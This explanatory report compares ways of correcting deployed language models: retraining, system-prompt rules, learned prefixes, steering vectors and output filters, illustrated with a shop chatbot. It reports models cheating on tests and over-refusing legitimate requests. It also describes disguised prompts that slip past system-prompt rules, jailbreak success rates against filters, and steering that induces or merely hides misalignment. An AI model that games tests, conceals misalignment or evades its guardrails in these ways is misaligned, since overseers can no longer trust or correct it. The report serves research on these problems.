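Moving the threshold had the lowest cost, even though retraining was counted as free in this comparison. But it relied heavily on people, who labelled 302 of every 1,000 requests in the first case and 572 in the second, compared with 110 and 133 for Brom's own retraining method. The result needs repeating because Brom made this comparison after seeing the data, and the threshold policy had come last in earlier tuning on shorter streams.

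### What retraining can do that a patch cannot

Retraining can remove the cause of a fault, while a patch leaves that cause in the weights. Training with new examples or rewards can weaken the shop chatbot's tendency to give in, including in conversations about warranties and safety that a patch for refunds may not cover.

Domingues and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Jan Dubiński and others in which some treatments for emergent misalignment only hid it. The models passed standard tests but still misbehaved when a prompt contained certain triggers.

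A retrained model of the same size also costs no more to run than the old one. Adding a 60-word rule to a million conversations gives the model at least 60 million more words to process, and a filter adds a check to every reply.

Finally, retraining can teach a model to behave differently in different situations. A fixed steering vector for brisker replies pushes every reply in the same direction, while training examples can show brisk replies to café owners and warmer ones to households. Retraining in this case is like refitting after a slope shift. A system-prompt rule can also contain conditions, but someone has to think of them and write them down.

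### When retraining is worth its cost

Harrison Katz, who leads forecasting at Airbnb, gives a simple rule. Retraining costs the same whether or not the world has changed, but keeping an outdated model is costly only if it has. According to Katz (2026), in *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, a company should therefore retrain when

probability of a shift > cost of retraining / cost of keeping an outdated model

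In Katz's example, retraining costs about $1,000 and an outdated forecasting model loses $500 a day. If the shift is certain, retraining is worth the cost if the problem would last more than two days. If the shift has a 25% probability, the problem would have to last more than eight days.

If a patch removes 80% of the daily loss, retraining can save only the remaining $100 a day, and the break-even times rise to 10 and 40 days. Side effects of the patch add to the remaining loss, which shortens these times. Retraining a large language model costs far more than $1,000, but the break-even time is still the cost of retraining divided by the daily loss it would remove.

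Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, plan over several periods. They add the error rate in each period to α times the number of retrains, where α is the cost of one retrain divided by the cost of getting every prediction wrong for a whole period. Suppose that training on one more period of data changes the error rate by at most L. Over T periods, the best number of retrains is then at most

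T − √(α/L)

With T = 12 months and L = 0.01, this allows up to six retrains if α is 0.36 and none if α is 1.44.

Regol and colleagues tested their method on several datasets, including one of electricity prices. With α = 0.9, the best possible plan never retrained and had a total cost of 2.68, while a standard shift detector retrained once on average and had a total cost of 3.27. With α = 0.1, the best plan retrained 5.6 times, for a cost of 1.93. The detector does not account for the cost of retraining, so it still retrained once, for a cost of 2.47. Regol and colleagues place large language models among the cases where α is high, but they did not test any.

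Sometimes a model should not adapt at all. If a fault in the shop's order system supplies wrong delivery dates, the chatbot will promise more refunds that customers aren't owed, but retraining on those records would teach it the errors. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) presents a policy for such cases that can alert a person instead of retraining. The policy also tests each new model on live cases before full release, so it can restore the old one if necessary.

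This policy did not match or beat simpler ones everywhere, as they had expected it to. When a retrain cost only as much as one wrong prediction, skipping the trial stage gave better results on 11 of 13 data streams. At higher costs, the policy beat never retraining, periodic retraining and detector-triggered retraining on four streams, each within a limited range of costs. On the stream designed to test corrupted data, it did bring back old models but lost to policies that simply retrained.

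## How far do system-prompt rules carry beyond the cases they were written for?

A rule in the system prompt usually works on requests like those its author had in mind. On unfamiliar requests, it may do very little or make the model turn away people it should help. Making the rule stronger often gives it more effect on unfamiliar requests, but also causes the model to wrongly turn away more people.

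### What a rule does to a reply

A language model chooses each next piece of text by scoring every possible piece and converting the scores into probabilities. How much a system-prompt rule changes those scores depends on the customer's message, the other instructions and what the model has already written.

A system-prompt rule multiplies the odds of a refusal by a factor that varies from message to message, whereas an intercept correction to a medical risk model multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor. Suppose the coffee-machine shop adds the rule "Answer only questions about our machines", and this raises the chance that the chatbot refuses a question about income tax from 2% to 30%. The odds of a refusal rise from 1/49 to 3/7, a factor of 21. For a question about water filters, which the shop does want to answer, the rule might raise the chance of a refusal from 0.1% to 1%,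 which multiplies the odds by about 10.

This can be an advantage, because a rule can state its own condition. The shop can write "Customers may return a machine within 14 days, unless it arrived damaged", whereas a manager who adds 290 to the forecast adds it every week, including holidays. But the model may not read "damaged" as the shop does, and might count a dented box as damage.

A model obeys a system-prompt rule only because its developer trained it to follow instructions. This training can matter more than size. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) cites a finding that people preferred the answers of an instruction-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The same post-training usually rewards helpfulness too, so a rule that tells the model not to help has to work against that training.

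### Off-topic requests in disguise

Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2026), in *OffTopicEval*, wrote system prompts for 21 specialised assistants, including one that books medical appointments. Each prompt listed what the assistant should and shouldn't handle, and included a standard refusal and some examples. The researchers then asked each assistant questions from general-knowledge tests, first unchanged and then reworded to look like requests the assistant should handle. One reworded question presented a fraction exercise as part of a compliance audit.

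Many of the rules failed when the off-topic questions were disguised. Meta's Llama-3.3 70B refused 70% of the plain off-topic questions but only 4% of the disguised ones.

Lei and colleagues then added a reminder after each user message, beginning "Forget the above text and focus on the system prompt". The table shows percentages for English questions without and with the reminder. The combined score is 2AR/(A + R), where A is the share of legitimate requests that the model accepts and R is the average of its two refusal rates.

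| Model | Disguised off-topic, refused | Plain off-topic, refused | Legitimate, wrongly refused | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 4 → 85 | 70 → 98 | 0 → 2 | 54 → 95 |
| Qwen-3 (30B) | 24 → 97 | 82 → 100 | 15 → 14 | 65 → 92 |
| GPT-5 | 63 → 73 | 98 → 99 | 1 → 2 | 89 → 92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 37 → 94 | 99 → 100 | 3 → 43 | 80 → 71 |
| Gemma-3 (27B) | 18 → 69 | 94 → 97 | 26 → 63 | 64 → 51 |

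The gains that Lei and colleagues highlight, 41 points for Llama and 27 for Qwen, are in the combined score. Refusals of disguised questions rose by much more, 81 and 73 points, with almost no increase in wrongly refused requests. The same sentence also made Gemini Flash-Lite and Gemma refuse far more of the people they were supposed to serve. The wording may be part of the reason, since "the above text" includes the user's question.

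The reminder did not carry over reliably between languages either, and testing it only in English would have missed the problem. With Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model, it raised the combined score by 8 points in English but lowered it by 48 in Hindi, where wrong refusals rose from 33% to 81%.

Some stronger models refused nearly all the disguised questions without a reminder (99% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 95% for Claude Opus 4.1). Lei and colleagues still got answers out of GPT-5 and a Claude Opus model by disguising a question further, so a high refusal rate applies only to the kinds of disguise tested.

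### Turning the rule up or down

A written rule has no numerical strength of its own, but Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, provide a way to give it one. At each step they run the model twice, once with the custom system prompt and once with a default one such as "You are a helpful assistant". They then choose the next piece of text from the scores

z(custom) + α[z(custom) − z(default)]

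where α sets the extra strength. If α is 0, the model behaves as usual. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) had already tried a similar contrast between a prompt with its rules and the same prompt without them.

In the shop's example, setting α to 1 applies each factor a second time. If refusing and answering are the only two options, the chance of refusing the tax question rises from 30% to 90%, and the chance of refusing the filter question rises from 1% to 9%. Setting α to 2 raises these to 99.5% and 51%. Increasing α therefore strengthens the rule's unwanted effects along with the wanted ones.

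Dong and colleagues found much the same when they tried the method on a sample of OffTopicEval. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1, a model with 8 billion weights. For the last row, they replaced the default prompt with one describing an overly helpful assistant that answers every question.

| Contrast prompt | α | Disguised off-topic, refused | Plain off-topic, refused | Legitimate, wrongly refused |
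|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1% | 18% | 1% |
| Default assistant | 1 | 15% | 61% | 27% |
| Default assistant | 2 | 30% | 81% | 56% |
| Overly helpful assistant | 3 | 5% | 63% | 4% |

The paper's headline gain of 45 points, from 18% to 63% in the last row, applies to plain questions, and disguised ones hardly benefited. For the other four models, contrasting with the overly helpful assistant made refusals of disguised questions slightly or clearly less common. This fits the formula, because if the model does not recognise a disguised question as off-topic, the two prompts give similar scores and leave little difference to amplify.

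Contrasting with the default assistant worked better on disguised questions, but all five models then refused more legitimate requests. (Dong and colleagues' text describes acceptance of legitimate requests as stable or rising, but their own results for this version show it falling.)

The best amplification strength also depends on the task. For format and length instructions, α = 1 raised strict accuracy by 1 to 8.5 percentage points, but at α = 2 four of the five models did worse than with no amplification. Behavior that goes against training needs stronger amplification. When told to act as a weak student, one Qwen model still solved 88 to 95% of school maths problems, depending on its size, and α = 2 reduced this to 11 to 30%. However, α = 2 also made the models worse at maths when they were supposed to be good at it.

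The method roughly doubles the computation for each reply. It also requires access to the model's scores, which a company that rents its model may not have.

### A prompt that nobody wrote

A vendor can send out a prefix, a short block of trained numbers, like a software patch. It works in the same place as a prompt but contains no words. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) describes a prefix 50 tokens long. It was trained first to make the model reproduce a safer model's answers, then to make it more likely to give those answers than the original model's. For Llama-2, with 7 billion weights, the prefix has about 200,000 numbers, or 0.003% of the model's size, and takes up 4.7 megabytes, compared with 13 gigabytes for the whole model.

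To test the prefix on unfamiliar inputs, the researchers trained it on one collection of prompts that tend to draw out toxic language and tested it on another. They also tested it on prompts from the first collection that they had held back from training. The next table gives the percentage of prompts for which at least one of 25 replies was toxic. The researchers tested the written rule, "Generate safe responses", only on the held-back prompts.

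| Model | New collection: no patch | New collection: prefix | Training collection: no patch | Training collection: prefix | Training collection: written rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (7B) | 84.2 | 5.8 | 99.2 | 12.5 | 83.1 |
| Llama-3 (8B) | 80.8 | 17.5 | 98.3 | 45.8 | 89.1 |
| Aya-23 (8B) | 75.0 | 0.0 | 96.7 | 12.5 | 90.3 |

The prefix carried over well to the new collection, and on familiar prompts it did far better than the written rule. But these models had no added safety training, and a three-word rule is a weak baseline. In a separate test on models the researchers had trained to follow instructions, a written rule reduced harmful answers from 68% to 28% for Llama-3 and from 70% to 57% for Mistral. A prefix reduced both to zero. Refusing every request would also give zero, so a developer would need to check that the model still answers harmless requests.

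The prefix reduced toxicity but also made replies less fluent, as measured by the probability another language model assigned to them. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, barely changed for the two Llama models but fell from 49.4% to 44.0% for Aya-23, which had the largest reduction in the toxicity test. Retraining with LoRA lowered Llama-2's toxicity score by 73%, compared with 69% for the prefix. However, LoRA trained about 200 times as many parameters and slowed the model by 24%, while the prefix slowed it by 2.5%.

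A prefix trained to fix one fault did not fix another. The toxicity prefix slightly increased the share of Llama-2's sentences with gendered words, from 66% to 70%. When the researchers then trained the same prefix against gender bias and, after that, against harmful requests, toxicity largely came back. The share of prompts with a toxic reply fell from 100% to 43% after the toxicity training, but was 85% after all three stages.

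A learned prefix can also make a model give nearly the same reply to different prompts. Arif and colleagues print two replies from Vicuna, another model, with a prefix against gender bias. One completes a sentence about a friend who likes gray, and the other a sentence about a friend who likes collecting. Both describe a sociable friend who is eager to learn, in almost the same words. The replies no longer use gendered pronouns, but they have also lost any connection with the prompts. Two examples can't show how common this is, but they do show that counting pronouns isn't enough to judge a prefix.

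### Rules that oppose a trained habit

A broad rule can apply to many situations its author never listed. *CheatBench* (2026) tested this by adding the sentence "Don't cheat!" to prompts for ten kinds of task. The average cheating score fell from 47% to 3% for GPT-6 Astra, from 46% to 13% for Claude Fable 5.1, and from 75% to 59% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. An instruction to solve the problem and submit one's own work did almost as well for GPT and Claude, but Gemini's score rose to 80%. With that instruction, Claude still cheated on 45% of the maths problems but on none of the writing tasks.

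Adding detail to a rule can help. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models a set of computer-security puzzles with internet access. The models tried to cheat on 33.0% of the puzzles without a rule, 18.6% with a short rule, and 8.5% with a stricter one that listed the forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure. Some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching for published solutions to looking for answers in the test system, although both rules prohibited both methods. One model, Gemini 3 Flash, tried to cheat on 30% of the puzzles without a rule, 70% with the short rule, and none with the strict one. Each figure for a single model comes from only 23 puzzles, but a swing that large is a good reason to test the exact wording on the exact model it will be used with.

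Prompts can also suppress faults indirectly. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) describes an automated search for odd habits that models pick up from their training data. Adding Anthropic's published system prompts made these habits much rarer in Claude models and harder to reproduce, but did not eliminate them. The prompts' detailed descriptions of good behavior may counteract the habits, or simply adding more text may have that effect.

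### Many rules and long conversations

Models are also less likely to follow every rule as more are added. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) asked five models to write short essays under 10 to 160 rules, such as including a certain word, and checked every rule with a program. Claude Sonnet 5 followed all the rules in 94% of essays with 10 rules, 75% with 20, 24% with 40, and none with 80. At 80 rules, no model followed them all in more than 2% of essays.

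Individual rules were followed more often than these figures suggest. If a model follows each of n rules with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, it follows all of them with probability pⁿ. Sonnet's results then imply that it followed each rule about 99.4% of the time when there were 10 rules and 96.5% when there were 40. At 96.5%, about 6% of the 160 essays with 80 rules should have followed every rule, but none did. Compliance with individual rules must therefore have fallen further, even though the added rules were easier on average than the original ones.

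Kutomanov measured the limit with much simpler rules, each of which told GPT-4o mini to replace one word with another in a meaningless text. This small, older model could follow about 37 or 38 rules with 95% accuracy, but only 18 or 19 when every word needed replacing. A real prompt has fewer but vaguer rules, so the shop can't safely rely on these numbers. Moving rules from the system prompt to the user's message doesn't reliably help. In Eliav's test with 160 rules, it raised compliance by 6.6 percentage points for Claude Haiku but lowered it by 8.7 for Gemini Flash.

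Models also follow rules less closely as a conversation goes on. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) simulated 50-turn conversations in which the user set style or format requirements. Across 11 models, average compliance fell between the first turn and the last by 26% with one requirement, by 38% with three from the start, and by 63% when the user added requirements one at a time. For the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the corresponding drops were up to 12%, 25% and 40%. Another language model judged the replies, which can make compliance look better than it is. Kutomanov cites an experiment with ten instructions in which a judge model passed 66% of replies and a program passed only 21%.

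Repeating the rules near the end of the input often helps. In an earlier experiment that Kutomanov describes, it raised compliance by an average of 22 percentage points in conversations of up to 20 turns. This suggests that models break the rules partly because they have trouble finding them among the rest of the input, which is consistent with Lei and colleagues' reminder helping some models.

An earlier mistake in a conversation can weaken a rule more than the conversation's length does. Lei and colleagues gave Llama-3.3 the role of a personnel assistant, and it refused 69% of disguised off-topic questions in a new conversation. After it had answered one such question, it refused only 3% of the next ones, and its refusal rate for plain off-topic questions fell from nearly 100% to 53%. Testing a rule only on opening messages would miss this drop.

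## When does a steering vector work as a constant correction?

A steering vector works best when roughly the same change in the network's activations would fix every input. It is the patch closest to an intercept correction because engineers add the same vector whatever the customer writes. But the network's later layers can turn that same addition into different changes in behavior for different inputs. In tests on multiple-choice questions, steering moved about a third of answers in the wrong direction. Applying the vector only to certain inputs can prevent much of this harm if the system recognises those inputs correctly.

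### Building the vector

A plain difference between two averages can pick up anything that happens to differ between the two sets of examples. Researchers therefore prefer matched pairs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, use questions with two possible answers, one of which shows the behavior. They run each question through the network twice, once with each answer filled in, and record the activations at the answer. With N questions, the vector is

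v = (1/N) × sum of [activation with the behavior − activation without it]

They also randomize which answer is labeled A and which B, so that v does not simply represent a preference for one letter.

The engineers then have to choose a layer. Tan and colleagues tried every layer on held-out questions and settled on layer 13 for a Llama-2 model and layer 21 for a larger Qwen model. Steering can fail entirely at the wrong layer. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026), steering factual answers in Google's small Gemma 2 model had no effect at the middle layer, a common default, but did have an effect near the end. To predict where steering will work, Billa applies the network's final output step to a layer's activations and checks whether this already gives the right next word. Across 24 concept families, the best score at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91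 with the largest steering effect, depending on the model. Vectors for continents worked well, while vectors for odd and even numbers did almost nothing. Billa tested only single-word completions, so the method may be a poorer guide to whole replies.

Strength also needs care, because activations are much longer vectors in some layers and models than in others, so the same multiplier can be negligible in one and overwhelming in another. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) therefore sets the strength as a fraction of the activation's length, so that 0.2 means adding a vector one fifth as long as the activation. The added vector then has a constant direction but a length that varies with the activation. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) reports that people still mostly find the strength by trial and error.

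### The same push in two dimensions

Suppose the coffee-machine shop now wants brisk replies for everyone, and each activation is only two numbers, (x, y). The number x is 1 for a household and −1 for a café. The later layers compute a briskness score, and the reply is brisk if the score is above zero.

If the score is y, gushing replies have y = −1 and brisk ones have y = 1. Every pair then gives the same difference, (0, 2). Adding this vector to any gushing reply raises its score from −1 to 1, so the same vector corrects all of them.

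Now suppose that the score is x × y. The engineers build their vector from 80 household pairs and 20 café pairs, which gives

v = 0.8 × (0, 2) + 0.2 × (0, −2) = (0, 1.2)

| Customer | Gushing reply | Brisk reply | Difference | Gushing reply plus v | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household | (1, −1) | (1, 1) | (0, 2) | (1, 0.2) | −1 to 0.2 |
| Café | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (0, −2) | (−1, 2.2) | −1 to −2.2 |

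The vector makes household replies brisk and café replies even more gushing. It also lowers the score of already brisk café replies from 1 to −0.2. The average score still rises by 0.72 because most customers are households, so the average alone would look encouraging. A larger multiplier would increase both the benefit to households and the harm to cafés. If half the pairs came from cafés, the differences would cancel and v would be zero.

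When the score is y, the problem resembles a location shift, since every input needs the same change. When the score is x × y, it resembles a slope shift. The push then has an effect of 1.2x, which depends on the input, so no single constant has the right sign for every input. This comparison is an inference from the algebra, not a finding of the steering studies. It is also limited, because the two corrections can fail for different reasons. An intercept correction moves every forecast by the same amount, so it fails after a slope shift, when the errors differ. A steering vector can fail even if every reply has the same fault, because the same push has different effects on different inputs.

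### How often the push goes the wrong way

Tan and colleagues tested 40 sets of questions, covering sycophancy, personality traits and attitudes that matter for AI safety. They measured how strongly the model preferred the answer that showed the behavior as they varied the vector's multiplier from −1.5 to 1.5. The effect differed widely from question to question. For several behaviors, the vector had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the questions.

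Some of the variation came from features unrelated to the behavior. For some behaviors the model was easier to steer when the desired answer was B, and for others when it was A or "Yes", even though the training pairs contained equal numbers of each.

The researchers also built vectors with ordinary prompts, then applied them after adding an instruction that encouraged or discouraged the behavior. Behaviors that were easy to steer before the change mostly stayed easy, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. But these correlations compare only the order of the behaviors, which would stay the same even if every vector lost half its effect. On average, the vectors worked less well with the changed prompts, particularly in Qwen. They also tended to carry over less well when the unsteered model behaved differently under the two prompts. That relationship was weak, but it is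 a concern for patches, which are meant to produce behavior that the model doesn't normally show.

Better training prompts don't seem to remove the reversals. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested seven kinds of prompts on 36 behaviors, some with added instructions or worked examples. All seven helped on average, and none was clearly best. Steering still shifted the model the wrong way on about a third of test questions (3% to 50%, depending on the behavior).

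In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, which extends this work, Braun (2025) looks for the cause of unreliability in the individual activation differences that are averaged to make the steering vector. Steering was more reliable when these differences pointed in similar directions and when the activations with and without the behavior formed two well-separated groups along the line between their averages. The lengths of the differences varied by about the same proportion for reliable and unreliable behaviors, so variation in direction was the more likely cause.

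One of Braun's measures makes the link with forecasting more exact. Let M be the average length of the individual differences divided by the length of v. If all the differences agree in direction, M is 1. If they partly cancel, v becomes shorter and M rises. M was around 2 for the most steerable behaviors and above 4 for the least steerable. Now write dᵢ for one pair's difference, the change that would carry that activation all the way to its partner. After adding v, the remaining squared gap is on average

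average of |dᵢ − v|² = average of |dᵢ|² − |v|²

The share of the squared gap that v closes is therefore at most 1/M², which is about 25% when M is 2 and 6% when M is 4. The same identity splits a forecaster's mean squared error into the square of the average error and the variance around that average, and a constant can remove only the first. Applying the identity to Braun's figures is again an inference. Much of the gap is probably unrelated to the behavior (it includes the difference between the letters A and B), which would explain how a vector that closes only a quarter of the gap can still steer well.

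Collecting more pairs would not close the rest of the gap, because for most behaviors a vector from 150 pairs already pointed in almost the same direction as one from 500. A forecaster averages several errors to reduce the noise in a correction, but when the errors depend on the input, even a precisely measured average is wrong for most inputs.

Braun's results are correlations from multiple-choice questions on one older model. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, appear to contradict them. Across 50 behaviors in written replies, they found almost no correlation (−0.045) between steering success and the size of the gap between positive and negative examples. But they used the raw size of the gap, whereas Braun's measure of separation compares it with the spread within each group. In the forecasters' results, whether a correction helps depends on the size of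 the shift relative to the noise, which is a reason to expect the two measures to give different findings.

### Too much of a good push

Bas and Novak steered the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 at one layer, with multipliers from 1 to 20. As the multiplier increased, the intended trait usually strengthened, peaked at a low or moderate value, and then faded. Coherence and relevance to the question fell throughout. Vectors built from more examples could be used with larger multipliers before the text became incoherent.

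The forecasters' formula for a partial correction also has a best strength in the middle, because beyond that point the added noise outweighs the benefit. Doubling the correction still moves the forecast twice as far, whereas doubling the strength of a steering vector can reduce the trait it is meant to increase. Engineers therefore can't predict the effect of a strong setting from tests at a few mild ones.

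The benefit also depended on the kind of behavior. The table compares steering with telling the same model what role to take, using average scores out of 100 for showing the trait.

| Kind of behavior | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misbehavior, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Personas, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

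Bas and Novak conclude that steering can change a model's general manner but can't supply the particular facts that a role requires. So the shop could try a vector for gushing replies but should put the new return period in the system prompt. Steering's small advantage for personality also came with less relevant and coherent responses. Across all trials, it reduced average relevance to 44 and coherence to 49, compared with about 80 and 88 for prompting. Those averages may include multipliers that nobody would use in a real product, so they probably overstate the damage from a carefully chosen strength.

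### Damage on unfamiliar inputs

When Yang and colleagues compared steering with prompting, their side-effect score covered losses in knowledge, mathematics, truthfulness and resistance to harmful requests. To test what happens when the inputs change, they chose each method's strength on English requests and kept that strength for requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The next table gives the changes from English to the other languages for the smaller Gemma 2 model, on the same scales from 0 to 2. The last column is the share of the overall improvement that remained.

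| Method | Gain in expressing the concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by another model | 0.96 → 1.03 | 0.11 → 0.20 | 0.01 → 0.02 | 100% |
| LoRA | 1.08 → 1.12 | 0.30 → 0.47 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 92% |
| Steering by a difference of averages | 0.31 → 0.31 | 0.27 → 0.61 | 0.26 → 0.58 | 46% |
| Learned vector, strength varying by token | 1.31 → 1.34 | 0.48 → 0.58 | 0.07 → 0.05 | 92% |

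The simple vector produced its target concept just as much in the new languages, but did more than twice the damage. Someone who checked only the target behavior would have concluded that the patch worked as well as it had before the shift.

An intercept correction that adds 290 to a forecast introduces the same noise in every kind of week, but a steering vector can do more collateral harm when the inputs change. For example, a strength that suited the shop's households may be too high for its cafés. The shift that makes a patch necessary can therefore also make it more harmful, although Yang and colleagues tested only a change of language.

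### When the direction is consistent but wrong

A vector that works on many inputs can also spread a fault widely. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a copy of the 27-billion-weight Qwen3.5 on insecure code. They ran 6,000 programming requests through both models, averaged the differences in activations, and added the result to the original model at four layers.

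The researchers then sent the models two sets of harmful requests on subjects such as fraud and disinformation. The original model gave no coherent harmful answers. With the vector added, it gave them for 23% of one set and 35% of the other, compared with 20% and 29% for the fine-tuned copy. The vector also caused more harmful answers than fine-tuning in the other five models tested. Adding a fixed vector built only from requests about code therefore weakened the model's refusals on unrelated subjects. In forecasting terms (again by inference), this is like introducing a location shift instead of removing one.

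Both test sets consist of harmful requests, so they give better evidence of weakened refusals than of bad answers to ordinary questions. Vectors from a model fine-tuned on secure code had no comparable effect, so the danger came from the flawed training examples, not from steering itself. But vectors built for harmless purposes can also do harm. Cao and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Chen Xiong and others in which vectors meant to reduce needless refusals or enforce an output format also made it easier to trick the models into giving harmful answers.

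The experiment also shows how a tester can mistake broken text for safe behavior. In a separate run at different strengths, coherent harmful answers rose from 0.3% at a multiplier of 1 to 37% at 2.5, then fell to zero at 5. They fell because the model had mostly stopped writing coherently, not because it had become safe. Only 4 of its 313 replies at that strength were coherent enough to count.

### Steering only some inputs

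Much of this harm comes from applying the vector to every input. Uniform steering assumes that every input comes from the group that needs correcting, which *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) calls naive. The obvious alternative is to add the vector only when a condition holds.

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, use one vector to recognize the input and another to change the behavior. To recognize harmful requests, they compared activations on 4,050 harmful and 4,050 harmless prompts and extracted the direction that best captured the difference. The system measures how closely each new request's activation aligns with that direction. If the result falls on the harmful side of a threshold, the system adds a refusal vector. Otherwise, it leaves the activations unchanged. The researchers chose the threshold and the layer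 for the check by searching over the training prompts.

Adding the refusal vector to every request made the models refuse harmful and harmless ones alike. The table shows the percentage of prompts held back from training that the models refused without steering and with conditional steering.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 | 45.8 → 90.7 | 0.0 → 2.2 |
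| OLMo | 53.1 → 86.2 | 5.2 → 6.0 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 → 83.3 | 1.0 → 2.4 |

These gains are large and the drawback is small, but how much the drawback matters depends on how common harmful requests are. If 10 of every 1,000 messages are harmful, the steered Qwen model would refuse about 9 of them and about 22 of the 990 harmless ones, so most of the messages it refused would be harmless.

The same method can restrict a model to one subject by adding the refusal vector whenever a request does not match. In most categories this worked better than a prompt telling the model to answer only that subject, and it also blocked kinds of request absent from the training data. It worked less well when the permitted subject resembled the others. Restricting a model to legal questions was harder than restricting it to hate speech, which differs more sharply from the other subjects. Lee and colleagues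 did not test questions disguised to look permitted, although such questions defeated many system-prompt rules. A disguise that changes the activations enough could prevent the method from adding the refusal vector.

An on-off switch also can't push different inputs in opposite directions, as the café example requires. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) keeps the direction fixed but calculates the strength from each activation, using a second vector w that it learns from examples:

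new activation = a + (w · a) v

In the example, w = (1, 0) makes the strength equal to x. Households then receive +v and cafés receive −v, and every customer's briskness score rises by 1.2. The patch now changes how the output depends on the input, as a refitted slope would, without changing the model's weights. In its developers' tests, this method did better than a fixed strength for nearly every model and task. To learn w, the engineers need examples from both kinds of customer, much as they would for refitting. If they have collected only household messages, they can't learn from the data that cafés need the opposite push.

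*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) is more cautious with unfamiliar inputs. Its method compares each prompt with a reference set of familiar ones, weakens the steering as prompts become more unusual, and turns it off for any prompt more unusual than all of those in the set. This limits the damage from using a vector on untested inputs, but customers who send such prompts get a weaker patch or none. If the shop needed the patch because café owners had started writing in, this method might withhold it from them until the engineers had gathered some café messages.

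Varying the strength within a single reply brings steering closer to prompting. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) argues that a prompt already acts like a steering vector whose strength changes from one token (a piece of text) to the next. Its method, which learns to imitate those changes, is the learned vector with varying strength in the language comparison above. It kept 92% of its improvement in the new languages, twice the share the simple vector kept. But its replies in those languages lost about three times as much relevance as the prompted model's, so a written instruction was still the less damaging patch on that test.

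## What do output filters correct, and what do they leave in place?

An output filter doesn't change what the model drafts, so if the filter works well, anyone who reads only the delivered replies can wrongly conclude that the model itself behaves well. Filters also make mistakes, and the number depends on the traffic as well as on the filter.

### From a score to a decision

Most filters use a classifier, a second and usually smaller model that estimates how likely a text is to be harmful. The operator sets a threshold, and the software blocks, replaces or reroutes only text that scores above it. A filter can also use a simple rule instead of a classifier, like the coffee-machine shop's check for refunds above 200 euros.

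*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a filter that returns a verdict, the main rule the text seems to break, a confidence score for that rule, and any other rules involved. An operator could block a request that almost certainly seeks help with a cyberattack, but send a possible request for regulated advice to a larger classifier or a human reviewer. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a system that uses a classifier to detect restricted biology requests to Claude Fable 5 and sends them to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology.

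Some filters work while the model is still writing. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe one that Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping with weapons of mass destruction. It first reads the user's message, then checks the reply in batches as it appears, always together with that message. The cheapest part is a probe, which reads the model's own activations and computes

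probability of harm = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the activation, w and b are numbers learned from examples, and σ is a function that turns any score into a probability. Unlike a steering vector, the probe does not change the activations.

The researchers set the threshold for some of their classifiers at the score where the filter would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. A threshold chosen this way may not suit other traffic.

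### What users see and what the model produces

Suppose 5% of the shop chatbot's drafts promise refunds that the shop does not owe, and a filter stops 95% of them. Customers then see such promises in 0.25% of cases. If the rate in the drafts doubles to 10%, the rate that customers see rises to only 0.5%. In a sample of 500 conversations, customers would see two or three bad replies instead of about one, which could easily be chance. The number of bad drafts would rise from 25 to 50, which the staff would probably notice. The shop therefore has to measure the error rate in the drafts, before the filter acts.

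Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that attempts to trick an unguarded model into giving harmful answers succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 4.4% when the first version of the company's filter was on. The filter stopped about 95% of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, but the model would be as easy to trick as before if somebody switched the filter off.

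Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. When Anthropic assessed Mythos 5 for misaligned behavior such as deception, it therefore expected Fable 5 to show a similar level.

Filters also complicate measurements of ability. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when its safeguards interfered with independent tests. The higher score is a better guide to what the model can do, even though the product people can use scored lower.

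A filter only removes an output, so its value also depends on what the user gets instead. On a test of AI agents called Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards diverted responses to the older Opus 4.8, although those tasks may also have been harder.

### How traffic changes a filter's errors

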